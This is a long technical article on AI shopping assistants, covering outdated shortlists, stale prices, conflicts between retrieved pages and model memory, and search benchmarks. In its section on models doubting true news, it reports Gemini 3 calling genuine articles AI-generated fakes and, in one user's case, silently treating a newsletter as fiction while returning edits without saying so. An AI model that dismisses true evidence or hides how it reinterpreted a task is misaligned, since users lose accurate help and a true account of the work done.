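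In 21 of the 27 conversations Mohanadasan tested, ChatGPT added brands the user hadn't mentioned to its search queries. *ChatGPT picks the brands before it searches* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that 68.9% of the brands in those queries also appeared in the final answer, compared with 2.1% of brands whose pages ChatGPT fetched without having named them in a query. Part of that gap must exist because well-known brands are more likely to appear in both places. The software vendor Genezio found this behavior less common, with ChatGPT adding a competitor in 16.5% of its background searches when users asked for a recommendation. But OpenAI confirms that memory plays a part. Its help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, says that the products ChatGPT shows depend partly on responses the model generates before it considers any new search results.

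As a result, a shopper may get current prices for an outdated shortlist. A model whose knowledge ends in June 2026 might search for the Pixel Watch 4 and two rivals, find accurate pages about all three, and never come across the Pixel Watch 5.

The way ChatGPT combines results may make this worse. PPC Land reports a finding by the company Peec AI that ChatGPT merges parallel searches with a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each page the score

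score = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

where the sum runs over the searches that returned the page and k is a constant, usually 60. A page that ranks fifth in two searches scores 2/65, or about 0.031, while a page that ranks first in only one scores 1/61, or about 0.016. If two queries name last year's watches and one describes the need, a mediocre page about the old watches can beat the best page about the new one.

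A model that starts with a wrong idea can also miss the evidence against it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on searches of small fictional document collections, where the right answer to every question was known. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this cut the share of trials in which search returned any evidence for the right answer by 55.5 percentage points, and cut accuracy by 43.5 points. Claude Opus 5 showed no drop on either measure. Because the wrong idea came from the user, the experiment doesn't show how strongly a product the models remembered would influence them.

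A model that relies on its memory can even search the wrong website. In *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*, Mohanadasan describes how ChatGPT restricted a search about the company Profound to profound.ai, a domain the company doesn't use, and got no results. A broader search found the right site, so the mistake wasted only one of the model's four searches.

### Adding the wrong year

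A model that doesn't know the date may also put an old year in its query, such as "best smartwatch 2023". Van Adrichem and colleagues found that two versions of the open model OLMo 2, once trained as assistants, gave 2023 as the current year in response to all ten of their prompts. That year appeared most often in the text used for that training.

According to *How Claude Code Search Actually Works* (2026), the search tool description in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes the current month and year. It also includes an instruction to use the current year when searching for recent information, so that the model won't look for 2024 documentation in 2026.

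Such an instruction needs careful wording. Hugging Face's chat program, chat-ui, once told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". As a result, models avoided the current year and filled in the search tool's date limits with old dates from their training. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* fixes this by supplying today's date in a format that the model can copy straight into the tool, such as 2026-02-25. It also tells the model to use today's year for current topics and to end any date range on today's date unless the user wants something else.

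Adding the right year to a search helps less than it seems to, because a guide titled "Best smartwatches of 2026" may date from January, seven months before the Pixel Watch 5. A limit in days is stricter, and ChatGPT seems to use one. In the queries Mohanadasan captured in August 2026, a number followed the search words: 2 for a share price, 7 for football results, 30 for product research and 365 for opinions on Reddit. He interprets this number as the maximum age of a page in days. That is a guess from a single account, but the numbers are higher for subjects that change more slowly.

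### Searching by need and by date

Describing the need avoids some of the trouble with names. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of rewriting search queries with a language model: adding keywords, adding a draft answer, and paraphrasing the question. It compares questions the model could answer from memory with questions it couldn't. The table gives the changes in search score for a collection of real web searches. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant pages are near the top of the first ten results.

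| What the model wrote | Keyword search, answer unknown | Keyword search, answer known | Search by meaning, answer unknown | Search by meaning, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra keywords | −1.6 | +1.6 | −8.6 | −4.4 |
| A draft answer | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| A paraphrase | 0.0 | +1.8 | −7.1 | −3.4 |

Paraphrasing the question did the least harm when the model didn't know the subject, probably because rewording a question doesn't require knowing the answer. With the search engine that matched meanings, the user's own words worked best. Abe and colleagues got these results with Llama 3 8B. A current model would write better keywords about most subjects, but not about products launched after its cutoff.

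A shop can apply this by having the model search for candidate products before it searches for their details. The model first runs two searches without product names, one for what the shopper needs, such as a watch that works with Android and lasts five days on a charge, and another for smartwatches launched since the month when the model's knowledge starts to thin out. The shop's software can fill in that month from a dated quiz. The model then searches for the prices of the products it found. It can add watches it remembers if it also searches for each one's successor. Nobody seems to have tested this exact routine on shopping questions, but it adds only two or three searches.

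### From a page to a price

Search excerpts are often too short to answer from, and those in Xiao and Yu's experiment were only nine words long. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first in the results, Claude Opus 5 chose that answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the page with the right answer, and in none of the 58 trials where it did. Opening the page isn't always enough, since MiniMax M2.5 still chose the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it had opened the right page.

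The system should copy from each page the maker's full model number, the price and currency, the seller, and whether the item is new or refurbished. The product's title is a poor substitute for the model number. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may simplify titles because merchants describe the same product differently, and when the names of two watches differ only in the last digit, even a small simplification can make the title match the wrong one.

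The date is harder to get right than the price. *AIA Forecaster* and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describe systems that predict events. Developers test these systems on past questions, so the searches must exclude anything written later. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that date limits failed to keep later material out. A search about the company Tapestry with a limit of 21 July 2024 returned live stock data, because the search tool read the current version of a page with a self-updating box. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a second model therefore ignores the stated publication date and checks each result using the dates in its text.

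A shop wants the newest information, but its pages mix old and new information. A two-year-old watch review may show this morning's price beside a verdict written before three rival watches came out. The system should store when it read the price separately from the date of the review.

Some pages give an automated reader no price. BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services to make websites easier for AI systems to cite, audited 1,101 pricing pages and found no visible price on 32.8% of them. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that the omission was deliberate on about four in ten of those pages, for instance because the company quotes prices only in sales calls. On the rest it was accidental. Most of these contained no usable price, while a smaller share loaded the price with JavaScript, code that a basic page reader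 doesn't run. Growth Unhinged, which found 57 of 77 public pricing pages fully readable to bots, also blames tabs and sliders that reveal text only after a click.

BeSeenByAI then took 136 websites with no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, what each brand cost. The assistants stated a price in 78.5% of their answers. For 50 pages that showed a price, they stated one in 96.7% of answers. They gave no price more than six times as often when the site lacked one, but still in only about a fifth of their answers.

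A stated price isn't necessarily wrong, since the assistants could have found it elsewhere, and about a third of the answers didn't cite the brand's own site. The clearest evidence of error comes from 38 sites where the assistants appeared to disagree, which the researchers checked by hand. They found ten wrong figures for the right company and six prices that belonged to another business with the same name. In 17 cases, the assistants had quoted different plans or billing periods. The test was run only once, by a company with an interest in the result, and its references to seats and plans suggest that many of the sites sold software subscriptions. Billing periods are less of a problem for computer parts, but near-identical product names could still lead an assistant to quote the price of the wrong part.

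A developer can reduce these errors by having software check that the quoted price appears in the page text beside the right model number. If it doesn't, the adviser should say it found no price. For stock, the system queries the retailer's inventory service. If it can read only a listing, it reports the time of that listing.

### When the search results are themselves old

A search engine answers queries from an index, a store of copies of web pages that a program called a crawler made on earlier visits. A price in the results is therefore as old as the crawler's last visit to that page. A shop's own document store also goes out of date if nobody refreshes it.

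If a price changes at random r times a day on average, and the crawler returns every T days, the chance that the stored price has changed since the last visit is, averaged over the time between visits,

1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)

The intervals in the table are illustrative.

| Average time between price changes | Time between refreshes | Chance that the stored price is out of date |
|---|---|---|
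| 30 days | 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 1 day | 2% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 96% |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 12% |
| 1 minute | 15 minutes | 93% |

Opening the page doesn't always get the current price, because the tool that opens it may store copies too. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, describes a page-fetching tool that stores pages for 15 minutes. That delay hardly matters for a watch whose price changes once a month. For a price that changes by the minute, the system needs a direct data tool (the last row of the table), which sends the product's identifier to the seller's database and returns the price, the stock and the time of the reply. The price can still change before the shopper pays, so the checkout should request it again.

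### Comparing the sources

No single source covers every part of a recommendation. The entries below are rough judgements because freshness varies widely between sites and shops.

| Source | Freshness | What it leaves out | Whose interest shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web search | As recent as the crawler's last visit | New products with few pages, prices that crawlers can't read | Sites that write to rank highly, and the search company |
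| Review sites | Verdicts from the day of the test, sometimes with live prices | Products the site never tested, faults that appear later | Readers, but also shops that pay commission on sales |
| Maker's pages | Usually current from launch day | Rival products, discounts elsewhere, most weaknesses | The maker |
| Retailer feeds | Minutes to days, depending on how often the shop sends data | Other shops, independent opinions | The retailer, which wants to sell what it has |
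| Price-history services | Past prices up to the latest check | Shops they don't track, personal discounts, delivery costs | Often shops that pay commission |
| Structured product databases | As recent as the feeds and pages behind them | Sellers and products that nobody has listed | The company that runs the database and ranks the sellers |

Business deals can influence even a general search. Vikati and Ong found that People magazine, better known for celebrity news, was among ChatGPT's top sources for product recommendations, and they linked this to OpenAI's licensing deal with the magazine's publisher. The deal may be the reason, but the magazine also publishes a lot of shopping articles, which could explain it too.

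Feeds supply more complete data than web pages. Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, found that ChatGPT's offers from merchant feeds always included the brand, while those from crawled product pages never did. The label for the best price appeared on all feed offers but only 21% of the others. But feeds narrow the choice of merchants. Profound found that when ChatGPT began to rely on feeds more in July 2026, the share of offers from the ten most frequent merchants rose from 22.5% to 41.8% within days, and the number of merchants fell by more than a fifth.

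The best-known structured database is Google's Shopping Graph, which holds product listings from many shops and supplies ordinary Google results and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Because it lists what shops have for sale, it favours available products, which aren't always the newest. In one of Vikati and Ong's tests, AI Mode recommended a refurbished 2020 MacBook Air over the 2025 model, though both were in the same price range.

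Two services can also show different prices from the same database. The research company Productrise tracked more than two million listings in August 2026. Shopifreaks' *Google AI Mode shows products as more expensive than Google Shopping* (2026) reports that, for products that appeared in both AI Mode and traditional search, AI Mode's main price was 21.6% higher on average and the main seller differed in 49.6% of cases. Google replied that it had not verified the figures and that both services use the Shopping Graph. Prices can differ despite the shared database because one product can have many sellers and each service selects which to show first. Only 1.28% of products in traditional search also appeared in AI Mode for the same query on the same day, so the comparison covers a small part of the market. An adviser with access to such a database should still read every offer for the chosen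 model.

### Tools built for shopping

On 24 November 2025, OpenAI launched a tool that handles this whole process. It is the tool that questioned Bonifield and then ranked the Vivoactive 5 first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), it runs on a version of GPT-5 mini trained for shopping with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

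OpenAI tested the tool on difficult requests with many constraints and measured the percentage of recommended products that met all the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports 64% for shopping research, 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search. Search Engine Journal also reports 37% for ordinary search but only 52% for shopping research, which would put it behind GPT-5-Thinking. On either figure, shopping research beat ordinary search, but more than a third of the products it recommended failed at least one requirement.

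The measure also misses the fault Bonifield found three days after the launch. A Vivoactive 5 that meets the buyer's budget and battery needs counts as fully accurate, even if the guide doesn't mention the Vivoactive 6. OpenAI did warn that the tool could get prices and availability wrong, and advised shoppers to check the merchant's site.

Evertune's *As ChatGPT Revamps Shopping, These Retailers Still Dominate* tracked more than 200 shopping questions and found that the share of ChatGPT responses with shopping features rose from 8% in October 2025 to 87% in February 2026. *The New Face of ChatGPT Shopping* (Robinson, 2026) describes the tables OpenAI added in March 2026, which compare products side by side and often name an overall winner. These tables make it easier to compare the watches they list, but they don't show whether the search missed one.

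The larger change was in where the products came from. On 10 July, the day after GPT-5.6 was released, the share of product recommendations that ChatGPT took from its feed-based catalogue jumped from 8.26% to 61.54%, according to Profound. By late August, Mohanadasan was seeing separate catalogue lookups for physical goods such as robot vacuums. Each lookup was a list of product names, so the catalogue could supply current prices for the listed vacuums without showing a newer model.

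Product cards and written advice can also come from different searches. In an experiment by Semrush, a company that sells marketing software, ChatGPT used one set of queries to write its answer and another, sent to Google Shopping, to choose the products displayed beside it. The text could discuss one generation of a watch while the card shows another. Software can compare the model numbers in the text and the card before the shopper sees them.

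In November, OpenAI added verified Business Agents, which answer shoppers' questions on behalf of eligible US online businesses, according to *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (EconoTimes, 2026). *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* (Moore, 2026) presents them as a way to connect businesses with new customers. A retailer's agent may be a good source on that retailer's stock, but the retailer has little reason to have it mention a better watch at another shop.

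Just before Black Friday, Felicio (2026) reported in *ChatGPT ganha recurso de alerta de preços para monitorar ofertas* that another new feature lets people schedule automatic product searches and receive price alerts. A scheduled search detects a price drop only when it runs, so it can miss a sale that lasts an hour.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system that lets some of the company's agents complete purchases with the user's approval, starting with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. An outdated price in a buying guide wastes a few minutes of the shopper's time on the merchant's site, but an agent that pays needs to recheck the model number, price and stock just before it asks for approval.

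## When the fetched fact contradicts the model's memory

Retrieving a current page helps only if the model uses it. Suppose a search returns Google's announcement of the Pixel Watch 5, but the model learned in training that the Pixel Watch 4 was Google's newest watch. Researchers call this kind of contradiction between a model's input and its training a context-memory conflict. Early studies seem to disagree about which source models usually follow, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers created the conflicts.

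### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained a version of Google's T5 to answer questions from passages, and swapped names in the passages to create conflicts with the model's memory. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When the team changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions that the model got right with the original text.

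A model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept it up to 75% of the time. Many other answers matched neither version of the passage. For example, when an altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

To compare the two sources directly, Longpre and colleagues ignored such answers and calculated

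memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

In one test, the ratio was 27.1% for questions whose answers had appeared in the model's question-answering training and 1.5% for other questions. The model therefore mainly repeated answers it had seen in that training. For those familiar questions, the ratio also rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

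In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that swapping names in a passage left clues that it had been altered. In one of their examples, a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The team therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One stated that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited an official government website. Eight models then chose between their remembered answer, the false passage's answer and "uncertain".

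When shown two fluent false passages, the models kept their remembered answer 1.7% to 15.8% of the time (3.7% for ChatGPT), excluding "uncertain" responses. When one passage supported the remembered answer and another contradicted it, they kept it 43% to 65% of the time, so a single old review among the search results could be enough to make a model recommend last year's watch.

### One explanation for the difference

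Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies of these conflicts disagree because they mix up three situations, each with its own main influence:

- The model sees one document and a question. The main influence is how coherent and assertive the document is.
- The model's remembered answer is also in view, for example because the model has just stated it. The main influence is how firmly the model learned the fact.
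- The instructions tell the model which source to use. They can override the other influences.

On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both studied a single source, but with evidence of different quality. Jeripity Venkata reports that 47% of answers came from memory in the first study and 96% came from the document in the second. But Longpre and colleagues report maximums of 20% and 75%, not 47%. The 96% fits ChatGPT's result with two false passages, but on the same test GPT-4 followed the passages 91% of the time and Google's PaLM2 84%. Another contradiction that the framework is said to resolve rests on a faulty citation. The reference for one side is credited to a different team but has the identification number of Xie and colleagues' own paper, so the comparison is between two experiments from the same paper.

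The coherence explanation still has good support, because Xie and colleagues found that the same models tended to keep their remembered answer when a document had swapped names and to accept the document's answer when the text was fluent. But coherence doesn't explain the gap between 27.1% and 1.5%. The documents in both groups had the same kind of swapped name, so how well the model had learned the answer must matter even when it is given only one document.

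Jeripity Venkata also ran new experiments, using 450 of Mallen and colleagues' questions about famous and obscure subjects. Each of five models was given one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film. In one condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then received a message that a new source disagreed. A smaller test with 100 questions varied only the instructions. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

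| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instructions made the largest difference for four of the five models. For DeepSeek, having already answered mattered more, though about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

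GPT-5.5's answers about popular subjects were harder to change. After giving its own answer, it switched to the false one for 94.6% of the least-known subjects and 71.0% of the best-known. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% as the rate for the best-known.) If the same pattern holds for products, a model will drop what it remembers about an obscure watch more readily than what it remembers about last year's best-seller.

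These experiments support the second and third parts of the framework better than the first, because Jeripity Venkata did not vary how coherent the false text was. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so in many trials the false text did not contradict a correct remembered answer.

Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said before had almost no effect, and it still adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time. It resisted more when its earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own message. An adviser that names a watch before searching may therefore favor its first choice over the search results, so it should search before it recommends anything.

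### What tips the balance inside a model

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 downloadable models with up to 32 billion weights. The basic prompt stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland.

Larger models tended to favour the remembered capital, as in Longpre and colleagues' study. Seventeen of the 31 models were also more likely to favour it when the country's name was more common in ordinary text. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such link. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts firmly.

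The wording of the question had the biggest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". A shop that tests its adviser with only one phrasing could conclude that the model always follows the page, or that it almost never does.

Replacing the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer. This fits the coherence explanation, but irrelevant text could have a similar effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the falsehood and the question, one model's rate of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph lowered the rate in several other models.

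A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the team used a method called the logit lens to convert each layer's intermediate result into probabilities for the next word. In every family of models, a clear gap between the remembered and the false capital appeared only in the second half of the stack. The preference becomes readable at that point, but the computation that produces it may start earlier.

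The models completed raw text, without the chat format that assistants use, and wrote at most ten tokens. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial shopping adviser would behave, but the models' sensitivity to wording is a good reason to test such an adviser with many versions of the same question.

### When the page is right

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers planted a falsehood in the document, so following the document counted as an error. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a well-known test of this kind, six leading models gave up a correct answer for a false retrieved one more than 60% of the time. In a changing market, the retrieved fact is often the true one, so a model giving advice needs to follow the document over its memory when it reads about the Pixel Watch 5, even though these tests would count that as an error.

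Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a real document with the right answer. For example, one model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document gave the correct answer, cholera.

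Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The two models with full results, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average. In about 21% of cases, they misread the page and replaced the old answer with another wrong one. This was about ten times as common as keeping the old answer.

The models were more likely to keep giving the old answer when the document also mentioned it. This is common in product reviews, since a review of the Vivoactive 6 will usually compare it with the Vivoactive 5. Kortukov and colleagues also gave the models only documents known to contain the right answer, whereas a live search may return documents that don't.

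Whether a model should follow the page depends on how reliable each source is. Let m be the chance that the remembered answer is still right and c the chance that the page is right. If the sources make errors independently, and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the page is

c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + m(1 − c)]

The page is right in more than half of conflicts whenever c is greater than m. Suppose pages are right 90% of the time, so c is 0.9. In the earlier product-line example, the remembered answer had a 51% chance of being wrong after a year, so m is 0.49 and the page is right in about 90% of conflicts. For a fact that never changes, such as the year an old watch came out, m might be 0.97, and the page is then right in only 22% of conflicts. In an experiment with planted falsehoods, c is zero, so the results can't show whether a model tells these two cases apart well.

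### Models that doubt true news

A model that checks what it reads against its memory will catch some falsehoods, but it may also reject true reports of anything that happened after its training. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes a well-known example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, shortly before its release. The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy gave it articles and images as proof, it said they were AI-generated fakes and listed details that supposedly gave them away.

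Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, from dig.watch, reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024. Karpathy suspected that he was using an early version with an outdated system prompt, so the episode may be weak evidence of how the public version behaved.

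Users later reported milder forms of the problem with the released model. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit a piece on recent events. The system prompt gave the correct date, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction. It returned the edits without mentioning this. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described similar reasoning about real search results, including a suggestion that the model GPT-5.2 was speculative. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, but the model used a lot of time and tokens to reach them. In a shop, such a model might find the Pixel Watch 5 and present it as a rumour.

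In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured this kind of doubt in four 2026 models. They showed each model news passages one at a time, along with the date, and asked whether each was fabricated. The news was more recent than anything the models knew.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
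| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

A shop that used this question as a filter would lose a lot of good information. If one page in 100 were fabricated, the filter would flag that page and about 45 of the 99 genuine ones.

The models showed almost no such doubt when asked to use the news. Zhang and Stadie put a fabricated article among the passages and asked for a forecast, such as whether a share price would rise. When making a single forecast from five passages, the models gave the invented event as their reason 95% of the time and questioned whether it was real in only 6% of their explanations. So newer models do reject true news, at least when asked to look for fakes, but otherwise they may accept almost anything. Neither result shows that they can tell a real product launch from an invented one.

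A model that seems to reject a new fact may never have looked it up. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT and Perplexity told Wired that it had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The Tow Center therefore attributes the errors to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Before changing how an adviser treats its sources, a developer should check the logs to see whether the adviser fetched any.

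### Getting the model to use the page

The easiest remedy is an instruction, and Jeripity Venkata's results show that one can have a strong effect. But telling the models to "use only the document" made all five adopt falsehoods, so that instruction suits a retailer's own price feed better than the open web. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge. That could prevent errors about facts that don't change, but it would also make the model more likely to reject a watch launched after its cutoff.

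A dated instruction like this one can separate the two cases: "Today is 5 December 2026. Your training data ends in June 2026. For prices, stock and the newest products, use the most recent trusted page. An unfamiliar product name may simply be new." Phan and Nguyen's results suggest putting the date in the question as well as in the system prompt. Gemini 3's reasoning shows that a date alone may not be enough, so the example also includes what the date means for unfamiliar products. None of these studies tested this wording, so a shop would need to test it on products launched after the model's cutoff.

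Another remedy is to have the model copy the sentence that supports its claim, along with the page's date, before it writes the recommendation. Software can then check the quotation against the page, just as it checks a price. Longpre and colleagues tested a stricter version, a model that could answer only by copying words from the passage. It almost never gave the remembered answer, but it copied the wrong words at least 15% of the time. A quotation check would therefore catch a price from memory, but not last year's price if the model copied it from the same page.

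Developers who control a model's weights can train it on examples where the passage contradicts its memory. Longpre and colleagues added training examples in which a name in the passage was swapped for another and the new name was the correct answer. These examples equalled about a quarter of the original training set. On questions from the training set, the memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose by 7.1 percentage points on Natural Questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4.4 points on news questions, but fell by 6 points on the original training questions, where memorised answers had helped. The risk is that a model trained to rely on every passage will also repeat errors in those passages.

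Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the system chooses each word. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The system calculates the scores twice, once with the retrieved page in the input and once without it, then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

The number a sets how strong the adjustment is, and a = 0 leaves the model's usual scores unchanged. The table shows an invented example with a = 0.5 that treats each answer as a single word.

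| Answer | Score without the page | Score with the page | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New watch | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Old watch | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.8 |

Reading the page raised the new watch's score and lowered the old one's, but the old watch still led by 2.2 to 2.0. The adjustment extends each change by another half, so the new watch leads by 3.0 to 1.8. If these were the only two options, the adjustment would raise the new watch's probability from 45% to 77%.

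The method can fail when the page names both watches. Suppose a comparative review raises the old watch's score from 3.0 to 3.4. Its adjusted score is then 1.5 × 3.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 3.6, which beats the new watch's. With a stronger setting, a = 1, the new watch would win, 4.0 to 3.8, but any error on the page would also get more weight.

Context-aware decoding also roughly doubles the computation for each word and needs the model's scores for all the likely next words, which many commercial services don't provide. A shop that uses one of these services can still use an instruction that includes the date and a quotation check.

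## How much search helps, and what happens when pages disagree

A model that follows the page it reads still has to choose between pages when they disagree. A search for Google's newest watch may return the August 2026 announcement of the Pixel Watch 5, a 2025 review that calls the Pixel Watch 4 the newest, and a shop that sells both. Researchers have measured how often models with search answer such questions correctly, and some have given models conflicting pages to see which kinds cause the most errors.

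### GPT-4 and the first large gains

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted into four groups. Some answers never change, some change over several years, and some change within a year. The questions in the fourth group rest on a false assumption, which the model has to point out.

On 26 April 2023, the team put 500 of the questions to GPT-4, whose knowledge ended in 2021. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it was true and current. GPT-4 scored 28.6% overall and 12.0% on the fast-changing questions. The team then typed each question into Google and gave GPT-4 ten results with their sources and dates, sorted from oldest to newest. Its score rose to 75.6% overall and 59.2% on the fast-changing questions. Google's top result was right only 39.6% of the time, so GPT-4 improved on it considerably by comparing several results.

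The number of search results mattered most. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result, 70.6% with five and 77.6% with fifteen. The order of the results mattered little. With plain text excerpts, GPT-4 scored 74.8% when they were sorted by date and 72.4% when they were shuffled.

Telling GPT-4 to check each question for false assumptions raised its score on questions that contained them from 71.0% to 77.4% and hardly changed its overall score. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5's overall score from 56.0% to 35.2%. A shop that switches to a cheaper model therefore needs to retest its instructions.

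### Search gains on fast-changing facts

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a harder test called TREK. It has 144 questions about fast-changing facts: 49 multi-step questions from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek (a test for search agents) and 64 from SealQA. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that bring up conflicting or useless search results, and revised each one until several models kept failing it.

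Thirteen models answered the TREK questions with and without search. The table shows nine of them, all set to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.4% | 58.3% | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% | 26.4 |
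| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.9% | 34.7% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |

One question is worth 0.7 points, so the last two models gained only six and three correct answers, which could be chance. The questions are all in English and cover general subjects such as sports, politics and finance. They include no requests for product advice, and the facts change over days or weeks, not minutes. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models and methods than for predicting a shop's error rate.

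The scores without search probably also overstate how well the models would do on newer information. Of the 144 questions, 91 concern the state of the world in 2025, and GPT-5.4's knowledge runs to the end of August 2025, so it could have learned many of the answers in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, which may be why search helped it more. Search should help even more with products launched after a model's cutoff.

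Results depended on the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with Tavily, an independent search service, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both lower than its score with no search. With Tavily, the entire net loss came from the InfoDeepSeek questions, of which GPT-5.4 got 6 right instead of 17. Qwen3.8-27B gained from every tool, with scores from 31.9% to 47.2%. A shop that rents a strong model and connects it to a different search service can't rely on scores measured with the built-in one.

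Longer reasoning helped some models a lot. With search but without the high-effort setting, GPT-5.4 scored 44.4%. Turning the setting on raised text-processing costs from about 1.4 cents to 8 cents a question, before search fees. Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing from the same change. Pham and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 did best at medium effort on their hardest questions. They suspect that when search results are poor, longer reasoning can make a model rely more on misleading evidence.

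### Results for newer models

TREK doesn't cover the models OpenAI and Google have released since, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scores on other tests of 2026 models vary widely with the difficulty of the questions.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on simple facts that had changed since 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of the direct questions correctly from memory. With its own search, it correctly answered 93.5% of those it didn't decline. Six setups of downloadable models scored between 85.8% and 95.4% using the same stored search results.

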